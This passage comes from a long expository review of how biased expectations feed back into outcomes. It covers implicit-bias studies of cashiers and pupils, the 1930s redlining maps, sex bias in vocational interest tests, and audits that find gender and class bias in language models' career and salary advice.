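All four differences are statistically significant. The changes for majority cashiers are not significant at the usual 5% level, but if they are real, about half of the difference in scanning speed comes from majority cashiers working faster under biased managers.

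The stores posted schedules weeks ahead, so cashiers knew which manager they would work with each day. When minority cashiers came in on a day with a biased manager, they did not arrive later or leave early, but they were less likely to stay after their shift ended. The chain paid by the hour, and Glover and colleagues estimate that managers' bias reduced minority cashiers' pay by about 2.5%. The data came from time clocks and tills, so the results could not have come from biased managers marking cashiers harshly and must reflect a change in the cashiers' behaviour, as in an outcome loop.

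The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the period studied, so some might have become biased because minority cashiers had disliked them and worked badly for them. Glover and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely because minority cashiers did not report disliking biased managers and the effects seem to come at least partly from what the managers did.

### What the managers did differently

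Glover and colleagues telephoned former cashiers to find out how managers had behaved, and about half responded. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, gave them worse registers or break times, or made them less confident. Biased managers were less likely to send them to clean, the least popular task.

Glover and colleagues conclude that these managers mostly avoided minority cashiers. A manager who talks to a cashier less will also ask her less often to clean or to stay late, and she may put in less effort when nobody seems to notice her work. The interviewers in the experiment by Word and colleagues were also distant with Black applicants.

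The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the effect itself. Cashiers scanned 1.5 more articles per minute with managers they later remembered, and minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager who was one standard deviation more biased. Multiplied together, these figures account for only about 0.02 of the 0.28 articles per minute. But remembering a manager a year or more later is a crude measure of contact, so the true share could be much larger.

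### Equal averages in the chain's records

On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers were about half as likely as majority cashiers to be absent, and they served 9% more customers. Averaged over all days, the two groups performed about equally well, so an analyst with only these averages would probably conclude, wrongly, that bias had no effect on performance.

Glover and colleagues propose that the chain held minority applicants to a higher hiring standard. If biased managers make minority cashiers perform worse, an employer will correctly expect less from minority applicants than from others with the same qualifications, and so require stronger qualifications from them. Consistent with this, 16% of the minority cashiers surveyed had studied beyond high school, compared with 5% of the others. But the comparison on unbiased days uses about a tenth of the data, and an employer who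 simply disliked minority workers might also have set a higher standard. The researchers also did not know which cashiers received a second contract, so they could not study the effect on later careers.

The chain was unlikely to notice the problem from its managers' results. Minority cashiers made up just over a quarter of the new recruits, and cashiers under biased managers performed no worse on average than those under other managers.

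### Girls and their mathematics teachers

In *Implicit Stereotypes*, Carlana (2019) studied middle schools in northern Italy, where pupils stay in the same class for three years, usually with the same mathematics teacher. Carlana gave teachers an Implicit Association Test that timed how quickly they paired men's names with science and women's names with the humanities, then matched the scores of 454 mathematics teachers with the results of 30,359 pupils.

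Head teachers try to make the classes in each year comparable, and they appear to succeed. Girls were no more likely than boys to have a teacher with strong stereotypes, and girls with well-educated mothers were no less likely than other girls to have one. The test concerned men and women in general, so a high score could not reflect a teacher's insight into particular girls. The effect was at least as large for pupils who finished school after their teachers had taken the test, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because teachers formed their stereotypes from the pupils in the data.

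At the end of middle school, girls scored 0.18 standard deviations below boys in the national mathematics test. The gap was about 0.15 in classes whose teacher associated mathematics with girls and 0.20 in classes whose teacher associated it with boys. This difference came from the girls' scores, as boys' scores did not measurably differ between the two groups of classes. Graders other than the pupils' own teacher marked the tests without knowing whose they were, so the girls really had learned less or performed worse.

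The loss was concentrated among girls with weak or average earlier results. In the lowest third, a teacher with stereotypes one standard deviation stronger widened the gap by 0.095, three times the average effect, while girls in the top third showed no clear loss. The effect may also take time to build up, since Carlana found no measurable effect after a year or less with a teacher. The estimate was 0.037 for classes that kept the same teacher for three years and 0.006 for classes that changed teacher, though this difference could be due to chance.

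About 800 of the pupils in Carlana's study also rated their own ability. Girls were 9 percentage points less likely than boys to rate themselves as at least mediocre in mathematics, and having a teacher whose stereotypes were one standard deviation stronger widened this gap by 4.8 points. Most of the effect remained when Carlana compared pupils with similar test scores, but it was not distinguishable from chance when the analysis used all three possible answers, "good", "mediocre" and "bad".

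At the end of middle school, teachers recommend an academic, technical or vocational high school, but families are free to choose a different one. Stereotypes that were one standard deviation stronger made girls about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a vocational school, relative to the boys in their class. Overall, about 17% of girls chose one. Fewer than 2% of pupils from vocational schools go on to university, compared with 74% from academic schools.

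This result is less secure than the one for test scores. It came mainly from pupils with no recorded score in the national test. When Carlana left them out, the estimate fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the widening also came from boys, who chose vocational schools less often when their teacher had strong stereotypes. Carlana found no reliable effect on the choice of a scientific school, and the effect on teachers' own recommendations was no longer statistically significant after she controlled for pupils' backgrounds.

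Boys scored 0.22 standard deviations below girls in reading, and the stereotypes of literature teachers had no measurable effect on this gap. Carlana suggests this may be because families teach more reading than mathematics at home, because reading tests register recent learning less well, or because girls are more vulnerable to the stereotype about mathematics than boys are to the one about reading. The data do not show which explanation is right.

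The teachers' association of boys with mathematics had some basis in fact, because boys were 1.5 times as likely as girls to score in the top tenth in mathematics. The association then helped to widen the gap it reflected, but only modestly, since three-quarters of the gap was still present in classes whose teacher associated mathematics with girls. Parents and earlier teachers may have contributed to this remaining gap, but Carlana's method cannot measure their influence.

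Both studies depend on the IAT, a disputed test. Some psychologists argue that it predicts behaviour poorly, and people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.56. If the unstable part is random noise, the true effects would be about 1.8 times as large as the measured ones. A harder problem is knowing what the scores represent, since in Carlana's data they were almost unrelated to what teachers said about innate differences in ability. The studies are therefore good evidence that it matters which manager or teacher a person gets, but weaker evidence that this is because of the manager's or teacher's conscious predictions.

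### Two forecasts for the same pupil

In *Teacher Expectations Matter*, Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020) used a nationally representative American survey in which two teachers of each tenth-grade pupil stated how far they expected the pupil to go in education. The researchers could see who finished college years later. The expectations were not randomly assigned, so the researchers used disagreements between the two teachers to separate the effect of expectations on pupils from the teachers' ability to predict how pupils would do.

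In a simplified, invented example, a mathematics teacher puts some pupils' chance of finishing college 10 points above the average, and their English teachers put it only 5 points above. If the teachers' forecasts agree only where they reflect the pupils' real prospects, then 5 of the mathematics teacher's 10 points are accurate and the other 5 are unfounded optimism. If forecasts had no influence, these pupils would finish college at a rate 5 points above the average. If the actual rate is 6 points above, the unfounded optimism caused the extra point.

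This argument assumes that neither teacher knows something true about the pupil that the other has missed. A mathematics teacher may notice a talent that never appears in English lessons, and if that talent helps the pupil through college, researchers will mistake the teacher's foresight for influence and overstate it. The argument also assumes that the teachers make their mistakes independently. If both share a stereotype, or both read the same misleading school report, researchers will count their common mistake as foresight and understate the influence. Researchers cannot tell from the forecasts alone which error is larger.

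Papageorge and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of college completion with respect to teachers' expectations is about 0.12. A 10% higher expectation therefore raises a pupil's chance of finishing college by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 50.6%. The effect on one pupil is small, but it lasts from about age 16 until the end of college.

Teachers were too optimistic on average, and Papageorge and colleagues found that white teachers were more over-optimistic about white pupils than about Black pupils. White teachers' forecasts were therefore more accurate for Black pupils, which put those pupils at a disadvantage. Suppose two pupils each have a 45% chance of finishing college, and a teacher forecasts 60% for one and 50% for the other. The second forecast is more accurate, but with an elasticity of 0.12, the first pupil's chance ends up about 1 percentage point higher. Correcting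 the first forecast would close the gap by lowering the first pupil's chance.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Who believes in me?* (Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge, 2016), examined where such differences come from. It compared two teachers' expectations for the same pupil, so the pupil's ability could not explain why the expectations differed. Non-Black teachers expected significantly less of Black pupils than Black teachers did, especially when the pupil was male or the teacher taught mathematics.

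### Which pupils respond most

Jussim's general conclusion that expectation effects are small applies to the average pupil. *Social Perception, Social Stereotypes, and Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, Eccles and Madon, 1996) examined how these effects differ between groups, using data on sixth-grade mathematics classes in Michigan. It compared pupils who had similar earlier marks, test scores and motivation but whose teachers rated them differently. The ratings had modest effects on most pupils' later results, but considerably larger effects on the results of African American pupils and pupils from poorer families.

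This design is weaker than Carlana's because a teacher may have noticed something real that the earlier marks and scores did not capture. But that would explain the difference between groups only if teachers had more of this extra insight into Black and poor pupils than into others. The grocery study also found its clearest effects among minority cashiers, and the Italian study among lower-scoring girls.

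Teachers can widen a gap between two groups even when they underrate both equally, if the lower-scoring group responds more strongly to being underrated. Suppose teachers underestimate every pupil by 10 points, and this lowers later results by 1 point in the higher-scoring group and 4 points in the lower-scoring group. The gap then grows by 3 points.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Making the Implicit Explicit* (Owen and Rury, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martínez in Peru, similar to Carlana's in Italy, which found that teachers' implicit gender bias affected how far pupils went in education and how they later did in the labour market. If this is right, the harm can outlast the pupil's time with the teacher.

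One possible remedy is to tell people about their own bias. Owen and Rury report that when Alesina and colleagues did this with Italian teachers, the teachers graded immigrant pupils less harshly. Owen and Rury tried something similar with the people the stereotype is about. They gave 876 students at a selective American university an Implicit Association Test (IAT) on gender and STEM subjects, told a randomly chosen group their results, and then checked the university's records.

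The men who learned their results became 8.6 percentage points more likely to take a STEM course in the following term. Women, grouped with a few non-binary students, became 5.4 points less likely to do so, though this fall could be due to chance. It was concentrated among women from under-represented minorities, poorer families and weaker academic backgrounds. The content of the result made no difference, so the mention of the stereotype may have mattered more than what students learned about their own minds. The intervention may therefore have widened the gap between men and women, which it was meant to narrow.

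In a 2025 experimental study of Italian high school students, which Owen and Rury also describe, De Paola and colleagues found a different pattern. Young women who associated STEM with men became more interested in it after learning their result, while those without the stereotype became less interested. The analysis had only 252 observations and measured stated interest, whereas Owen and Rury observed actual course choices.

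Owen and Rury's earlier work shows why the assignment matters. In *Implicit Gender-STEM Stereotypes and College Major Choice* (2025), they found that women who associated STEM with men one standard deviation more strongly were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to plan a STEM degree. This gap is much larger than Carlana's effect on school choice, but it is a correlation, and a woman who has already lost interest in physics may come to associate it with men for that reason.

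### The mortgage maps of the 1930s

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US federal agency, drew maps of over 200 cities that graded the risk of lending in each neighbourhood. The agency coloured the lowest grade red, which is why people call the refusal of credit to whole districts "redlining". A low grade could bring about the decline it predicted. If lenders avoid a district, residents cannot borrow to buy or repair homes, so house prices fall and lending there becomes riskier.

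Showing that this happened is difficult because the agency did not place its boundaries at random. A red district may have declined only because it was already declining when the agency graded it. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, therefore measured the differences between neighbourhoods on either side of a boundary and compared them with the differences across other, similar lines. Their follow-up with Martha Stinson, *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (2023), likewise uses comparison boundaries whose two sides had differed by a similar amount before the agency drew its maps.

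Suppose home ownership was at first 5 percentage points lower on one side of a map boundary, and also 5 points lower on one side of a comparison line that the agency had not drawn. If the gap decades later is 9 points at the map boundary and 6 at the comparison line, the method attributes 3 points to the map, on the assumption that the other 6 would have existed without it.

With this approach, Aaronson and colleagues found that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents on the lower-graded side and increased racial segregation in later decades. They attribute this to reduced access to credit and the lack of investment that followed. The agency mapped only cities above a certain population, so as a check they compared cities above and below this cutoff. This comparison led to broadly similar conclusions and does not depend on where the agency drew lines within a city.

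The economic historian Price Fishback and co-authors object that the maps mostly recorded existing patterns. *HOLC Maps* points out that researchers had used the boundaries to estimate long-run effects without a systematic study of how the agency had drawn them. If Black families already lived in the most run-down districts because of earlier discrimination and poverty, a map based on economic conditions alone would have given many of those districts the lowest grade.

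The objection is strong against the claim that the maps created segregation, but it does not by itself refute Aaronson and colleagues. In the loop formula, Fishback and co-authors describe the initial gap, while Aaronson and colleagues estimate how much the maps later added to it. A map can record a difference accurately and still enlarge it. The objection would undermine the estimates if the agency's staff had seen signs of coming decline that the census did not record, because the comparison lines would then look similar in the census data without actually being similar.

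The maps could have had these effects only if somebody used them. A boundary comparison shows only that the two sides diverged, not which lenders turned borrowers away. Data on house values and home ownership also do not show whether borrowers in red districts defaulted more often, which the grades were supposed to predict.

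## Audits of career tests and AI career advice

Audits of career guidance compare the advice that similar people receive, usually before anyone has acted on it. The field studies started with outcomes for cashiers, pupils and homeowners, and traced them back to how those people had been treated. In an audit study, the researcher changes only the group label in otherwise identical cases. This method works well for chatbots, which can answer the same question thousands of times. Many career tests don't ask for a person's gender, so researchers instead compare the results of real men and women who are alike in other ways.

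### One woman, two test forms

A vocational interest test asks people how much they like various activities, school subjects or jobs. Some tests, such as the Strong inventory, compare the answers with those of people who work in an occupation and enjoy it, so a student who shares many likes and dislikes with chemists gets a high score for chemistry. The Strong inventory first appeared in 1927 and has the longest history of any vocational interest test, according to *Interpretative Implications of Revision*, a comparison of two later editions.

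This method compares newcomers with the existing workforce. Until the 1970s, the Strong had separate forms for men and women. In *Female College Students' Scores on the Men's and Women's Strong Vocational Interest Blanks*, Munley, Fretz and Mills (1973) gave both forms to 90 undergraduate women. The women's average scores differed significantly between the forms, even for occupations that appeared on both, and so did the number of occupations in which they scored highly. Because the same women completed both forms, a difference between groups of women cannot explain the result.

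By then, sex bias in these tests had become a public issue in the United States. *Sex-Role Socialization and Employment Realities* (Prediger and Cole, 1975) reports that a commission of guidance professionals and the National Institute of Education, a federal agency, each defined it. The institute's guidelines were meant to remove anything that might lead people to limit the careers they considered solely because of their gender. Under this definition, a test can be biased even if it predicts people's careers perfectly.

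The Strong's two forms became one in 1974, but separate scales for women and men remained. The 2004 revision had 122 pairs of occupational scales, each with one scale for women and one for men, according to its publisher, CPP. The newer Strong 244 does not use gender in scoring, according to The Myers-Briggs Company's *Customer FAQ for Strong 244 assessment*.

Separate scales can also help women. If female engineers have different interests from male engineers, a woman who shares the female engineers' interests may score low on a scale built from men's answers. Another solution is to drop the questions that men and women answer differently. *A "Unisex" Occupational Scale for the Strong-Campbell Interest Inventory* describes a scale for pharmacists that dropped every item with a gap of 10 percentage points or more between the sexes. Only 20 of the 39 items were left, but over short periods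 the new scale was nearly as reliable and valid as the old one.

### Predicting careers or widening the choice

The psychologist John Holland sorted interests into six types that many career tests still use: realistic (practical and technical), investigative (scientific), artistic, social, enterprising and conventional (clerical). His own test reported raw scores, which are totals of a person's answers, so it suggested technical and scientific work to many more men than women, and social and artistic work to many more women than men. Holland saw nothing wrong with this, because he thought interest tests "simply tally the effects of one's life history and heredity".

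Holland and two colleagues argued in 1974 that the distribution of interest scores should resemble the distribution of jobs. Among employed Americans with at least some college education, 70% of women and 20% of men worked in social occupations, and 5% of women and 21% of men worked in investigative ones. They wrote that a test with very different proportions in its results would mislead many people into thinking they were suited to jobs that people like them usually didn't get.

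Prediger and Cole replied that by this standard a test in the 1850s should have suggested farming to nearly all men and homemaking to nearly all women. They recommended same-sex norms, which compare a woman's answers with other women's and a man's with other men's. Suppose women average 8 points on a mechanical scale and men average 16. A woman who scores 14 is below the average man but far above most women, who have had less encouragement to develop mechanical interests. They compared using one scale for both sexes to measuring "interest in snow" in Minnesota and Mississippi.

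The two sides disagreed about what would make people happy at work. Raw scores are the better guide if early socialisation fixes what people enjoy, but same-sex norms are better if people come to enjoy a wider range of work once it is open to them. Prediger and Cole acknowledged little evidence either way. Few women had worked in the occupations in question, so nobody could check how satisfied they would be there. Similarly, an employer in a learning loop can't check how well the applicants it rejects would have done.

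*Alternatives for Validating Interest Inventories Against Group Membership Criteria* (Prediger, 1976) showed that the choice of validity measure can decide the dispute. Prediger reanalysed data that Holland and a colleague had published on 985 college women. A "hit" means that a woman's highest score matched her preferred field.

| Preferred field | Number of women | Hits with raw scores | Hits with same-sex norms |
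|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative | 139 | 45% | 52% |
| Artistic | 117 | 49% | 46% |
| Social | 657 | 73% | 24% |
| Enterprising | 48 | 4% | 21% |
| Conventional | 24 | 29% | 54% |
| Average, each woman counted equally | 985 | 62% | 31% |
| Average, each field counted equally | 985 | 40% | 39% |

Raw scores look twice as good if every woman counts equally, because two-thirds of the women preferred social fields. But a test that ignored the answers and suggested social fields to everyone would do even better, since it would be right for 67% of the women. Prediger argued that counting each woman equally is right for predicting which careers people will enter. He preferred to count each field equally when suggesting careers for people to consider, and by that measure the two methods perform equally well.

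Prediger's argument matters for feedback loops because a test can score well on the first measure, the hit rate, by repeating the base rates. If women follow the test's suggestions, its hit rate rises and it appears more valid. In Prediger's example of a caste society, a test could achieve high validity by suggesting only the traditional occupations of each person's caste. A test that matched people to work they would enjoy would appear to predict poorly in such a society.

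The table also shows that same-sex norms identified five times as many of the women who preferred enterprising work, but missed three-quarters of those who preferred social work. Prediger accepted that either way of counting involves a value judgement.

Later results suggest that same-sex norms do not make long-term predictions worse. *Development and Validation of Sex-Balanced Interest Inventory Scales* (Hanson, Prediger and Schussel, 1977) describes a study of 1,073 community college students who took an interest test in 1970. Their highest scores matched their jobs or job plans five years later more often under same-sex norms than with raw scores (44% against 36% for women and 38% against 33% for men). These averages count each field equally, so they do not refute Holland on his own terms. Prediger, Cole and Hanson also worked for the American College Testing Program (ACT), which had its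 own interest test.

Some people objected that same-sex norms are themselves unfair because they treat men and women differently. ACT responded by writing new questions. Its staff tested more than 200 items on 10,211 people and kept 90 that men and women answered similarly. On the finished scales, the scores of men and women typically overlapped by 92%, and Hanson and colleagues report no loss of technical quality. So the measured difference between men's and women's interests depends partly on which activities a test asks about.

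### Engineering students whom the tests would send elsewhere

Half a century later, career tests still recommended engineering less often to women than to men, even when the women were already studying it successfully. Mary Blair-Loy and colleagues found this in *Steering Women out of Engineering* (2024) by giving engineering students two widely used tests, neither of which asks for gender. The Society of Women Engineers (SWE) summarises the study in its magazine.

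The first, the O*NET Interest Profiler, is a free test based on Holland's six types. People rate how much they would like different work tasks, and the test uses these ratings to assign them a main and a secondary type, which it links to occupations. The second, Traitify, shows 56 tasks or traits with photographs. People answer "me" or "not me", and the test assigns them to personality types that it also links to occupations.

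The women had similar grades to the men, were about as satisfied with their course and were as likely to plan to finish it. On average, they were as interested as the men in working with things, but scored higher on interest in working with people. The tests recommended engineering to women at one-third to two-thirds of the rate for men.

A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in recommendations if a test recommends an occupation only to people who pass a cutoff. Suppose a test measures how much a person prefers things to people, and men average 0.4 standard deviations higher than women. If the cutoff is at the overall average, 58% of men and 42% of women pass. If it is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, 9.7% of men and 4.5% of women pass, so women receive the recommendation less than half as often. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens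 with any strict cutoff when scores are bell-shaped.

Blair-Loy and colleagues studied students whose grades and satisfaction suggest that engineering suited them, which makes the result more convincing. In Prediger's terms, they measured the hit rate within a single field, and it was much lower for women. However, these women had chosen engineering anyway, so the study cannot show how many others, if any, gave up the idea after seeing a test result.

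### The defence that tests only report preferences

Neither test uses a person's gender, so neither can apply a group average to her. Her result depends only on her own answers, which means this is not statistical discrimination as economists define it. Defenders can also point to *Vocational Interests in the United States* (Morris, 2016), which cites research showing that interests predict educational and career choices, job performance and career success. Morris worked for the Strong's publisher, but the claim is common in the field. On this view, a test that recommended the same jobs equally often to men and women would hide real differences in what people want.

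The defence is persuasive about people's answers but weaker about how the test uses them. Someone has to decide which interests an occupation calls for, and tests often treat engineering as work with things. Blair-Loy points out that engineers also have to communicate with their team, clients and regulators. If so, an interest in people is a reason to recommend engineering to someone who also likes working with things, but the tests count it against her.

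*Rethinking STEM Career Guidance*, a conference paper from April 2026, tested the effect of matching people to occupations on measures other than interests. A nationally representative sample of 758 American adults completed measures of their interests, values, knowledge, skills and personality. The researchers compared each person's pattern of high and low scores with the pattern listed for each occupation in O*NET, the US database of occupations. They counted a correlation of at least 0.20 as a good fit, in line with the O*NET manual.

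For several STEM occupations, matching on skills or personality recommended the job to a larger share of women than matching on interests or knowledge did. Matching on knowledge may give results similar to matching on interests because people mostly acquire knowledge in fields they have already entered. The published summary gives no figures. If recommendations to men rose as much as recommendations to women, the gap would not narrow. The summary also does not show that the additional women would enjoy the jobs.

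Aptitude tests support the same conclusion. HumRRO's *Highlight Aptitude and Interest May Follow* describes a programme in Georgia in which more than 200,000 school students took aptitude and interest tests. Among girls in high school, 4.9 times as many had a high aptitude for manufacturing and engineering careers as reported a high interest in them. The aptitude results also suggested more options for boys, since 1.5 times as many had a high aptitude for patient care as were interested in it. HumRRO is a research organisation that develops such tests, and one of its staff co-authored the underlying paper. The ratios also depend on what the testers counted as "high", so they are a rough guide to how many students overlook a career they could do well.

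### What chatbots tell men and women to ask for

Users often reveal their gender to a chatbot, through a name or a passing remark, but not to O*NET or Traitify. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether this changes the advice that large language models, the software behind chatbots, give to people negotiating a job offer. Its two audit studies used 86,000 separate queries in total.

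The first study was exploratory and used 6,000 open-ended questions modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. The imaginary candidates were marketing managers, information systems managers or management consultants of two ages. Each candidate stated that they were a woman or a man, and everything else was the same. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age, by an average of $2,408.

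The candidates also got different advice about what else to negotiate. Women received 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support and 69% of those to ask for parental leave. Men received 89% of the recommendations about working with clients and 61% of those about stock options or other equity. Advice about standard items such as health and retirement benefits differed little.

Born and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for the second study, which tested four models with 20,000 queries each. This time, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the largest, at $15,915. Without Claude, the average gap for the other three models (Llama, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) is about $2,500. Born and colleagues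 therefore emphasized the consistent direction of the gap more than its average size.

The models also ranked 25 employment terms by priority. The table shows the largest differences. A ratio above 1 means the odds of a higher rank were greater for women.

| Employment term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
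| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

The models gave 10 terms significantly higher priority for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. To test whether the pattern followed traditional roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the less priority the models gave it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match with the stereotype and 0 would be no relationship.

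Because the candidates differed only in the gender cue, the cue must have caused the differences in advice. The models may not have responded to gender alone, however, since a first name can also suggest age, race or social class. Born and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using several names for each sex, all typical of white Americans. They tested only English-language questions about American jobs. Companies also update their models often, so the figures are for the particular versions tested.

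### Whether the models are only predicting what women want

Born and colleagues argue that the models' guesses would be statistical discrimination even if women do, on average, care more about flexible work, because the candidates had not mentioned any preference or family responsibility. In Phelps's formula, a decision-maker with no information about the individual relies entirely on the group average. Born and colleagues also cite research in which the difference between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw clearly how much long-term pay those terms would cost them.

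The defence works better for parental leave than for salary. A woman who wants flexible hours does not usually want less money for the same job. A model might recommend that she ask for a lower salary because women in its training data earn less, but a forecast of what someone will be paid is poor advice on what to ask for. If she asks for the lower salary, she may be paid less, which would make the forecast look correct.

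The possible loss in pay varies widely between models. If the whole difference in recommended salary became a difference in pay, and both candidates then received 3% raises, the woman would lose about $18,000 over ten years with Llama's advice and about $182,000 with Claude's. But nobody knows how much of the difference would remain after a real negotiation. Born and colleagues did not measure how users respond to the advice, and they note that it can affect careers only if people follow it.

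Users would also struggle to notice when a chatbot's advice depends on their gender. An employer can compare the terms it offers to men and women, but a candidate never sees the advice a chatbot would have given her if she had been a man. Each suggestion she receives may be reasonable, and she might have wanted it anyway.

The type of question an auditor asks also affects how many group differences the auditor finds, as an earlier audit shows. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) first told models to answer a knowledge test as a woman, a man or a member of another group. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. When people from the same groups asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) were significant. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly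 got lower figures than expatriates.

### School counselling with little or much information

The audits above gave few details about each candidate, while a real user may describe years of experience. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, therefore varied how much information the models received. They told six models to act as experienced school counsellors and collected 243,000 answers about imaginary students. The descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male", with "a student" as the control. The models answered on four-point scales, for example from recommending work straight after school to recommending a good university.

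When the label was the only information, the models rated poorer students' prospects much lower. In graduation planning, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of nearly one point. The gap in college counselling was similar, at 0.89 points.

Several minority groups were rated higher than the control. When the label was the only information given, African American girls scored 0.37 points above the control in college counselling, and Asian girls 0.36. Adamczyk and colleagues contrast this with research showing that teachers tend to underrate Black students, and suggest that developers may have overcorrected in training. But Hispanic boys scored 0.28 points below the control for gifted programmes, and immigrant students 0.34 below.

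A group can score above the control without scoring above other groups. For example, the model DeepSeek Reasoner rated students of every racial group, including white students, more favourably than the unlabelled student. Comparing two labelled groups gives more information about who would gain from the advice.

Detailed descriptions reduced the differences considerably, as Phelps's formula predicts. The average distance from the control, in either direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", and 0.07 with concrete facts, such as grades and attendance. The effect was just as clear for students with average grades, so it cannot be due only to a lack of room for differences at the top of the four-point scale, though that might contribute for students with strong records.

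Phelps's formula does not fit all the data. More information should shrink a group difference without reversing it, but some differences reversed. When a description was vague but positive, the models were more likely to attribute immigrant students' problems to a lack of effort. When it gave average grades, their responses were more sympathetic to these students than to the control. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings also stayed favourable when it was given concrete facts. GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, which suggests that a developer can avoid much of the problem.

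Asking students for their grades before giving advice therefore seems sensible, but it does not rule out a feedback loop, because the grades may already reflect how earlier teachers treated the student. The audit had to use the same grades for every group to isolate the effect of the label, so it could not detect any influence of group membership that came through the grades.

### Choosing a university and hiring

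Concrete information was less effective in an audit of university recommendations. For *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) created 360 student profiles covering 40 nationalities, three economic classes and three gender labels (male, female and transgender). They asked three small, freely available models to suggest master's programmes where the student had a good chance of acceptance.

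The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. Women and transgender students still got many suggestions in social policy even when the question included an engineering background, excellent results and internships. The models also suggested less prestigious universities to poorer students. On a scale based on world rankings, the average reputation of Mistral's suggestions fell from 0.96 for the richest students to 0.57 for the poorest.

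A lower-ranked university may be good advice for someone who cannot afford a famous one, but the question was about the chance of acceptance. Shailya and colleagues also note that many universities offer scholarships. The difference by gender is harder to defend, since a degree in engineering is a much better guide than gender to which master's programme would suit someone. All three models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

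A model that favors a group in one type of decision may disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave several models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked separately about hiring, qualifications and pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less pay.

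The pay gap was small, at less than 3 cents per dollar across all industries, and GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions to it. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were old by 2026. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the differences. If an employer followed such a model, more women would get jobs and gain experience, but at slightly lower starting pay. The extra hiring would work against an existing gap between men and women while the lower pay would add to it, so an audit of hiring alone or pay alone could suggest the wrong overall effect.

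### The step that no audit has measured

In a feedback loop, records inform a prediction, the prediction affects how people are treated, and the outcomes of that treatment enter the records. Audits of chatbots show that a group label changes the treatment, which here is the career advice. They do not show whether people follow the advice, how it changes their careers, or whether those careers affect the next version of the test or model.

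An experiment described by UBC Psychology provides some evidence for one of these links. It found that recommended roles can shape women's interests, at least within a single session. Interest tests could also plausibly affect the data they later rely on, because many of them use people already in an occupation as the standard. If a test discourages women from engineering, its standard for engineers will continue to be based mostly on men. Language models would affect their later data less directly, and none of these audits traced that effect.

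An audit can measure how differently a career tool advises men and women, but not how much its advice changes what they do, and the strength of a feedback loop depends on both. Suppose the share of men who enter engineering is 20 points higher than the share of women and, because of that gap, a career tool recommends engineering to a share of men 30 points higher than the share of women. If a recommendation raises a person's chance of entering engineering by 10 points, the tool adds 3 points to the next gap. The loop strength is the added gap divided by the original gap, which is 3/20, or 0.15. If a recommendation raises the chance by 50 points, the loop strength is 0.75, and if everyone ignores the tool, it is zero.

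An audit at a single point in time also does not show that the 30 points depend on the 20. A language model that learned from decades of text might go on recommending engineering mainly to men after the gap in the workforce had closed. It would push women away from engineering by the same amount each year, whatever the current gap. In the loop formula, this push belongs to d, the part of the gap that would exist without a loop. The harm could be just as great, but someone would have to change the model to reduce it, because a smaller gap in the workforce would not.

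Born and colleagues point out that a developer could instead design a chatbot to counteract stereotyped priorities, for example by encouraging women to ask for more. Users who know about the bias might discount what they read, or ask for the advice a man would get.

A randomised trial could measure how using gender in the advice affects careers. Researchers could give some job seekers advice from a model with their gender included in the input, give others advice from the same model without it, and compare what the two groups ask for, what they earn and what they do a few years later. To test whether these effects feed back into the model's advice, they would have to retrain the model on the results and audit it again. This would be easier where one institution both makes the prediction and records the outcome, as a college does when it scores its students' risk of dropping out.

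## Evidence from deployed systems in education, policing and medicine

Universities and school authorities that predict which students will drop out also record who graduates, so they hold much of the data needed to trace a full feedback loop. Police forces and hospitals hold similar data. But institutions usually keep better records of their predictions than of what staff did in response, and few evaluations examine what happens when the results are fed back into the software.

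### Risk scores and the choice of major

More than 500 American schools used Navigate, advising software from the company EAB. It estimates how likely students are to drop out if they stay in their current major, and shows advisers the risk as high, moderate or low. EAB trained the models on two to ten or more years of each school's own student outcomes, according to Feathers, in *Major Universities Are Using Race as a "High Impact Predictor" of Student Success* (2021).

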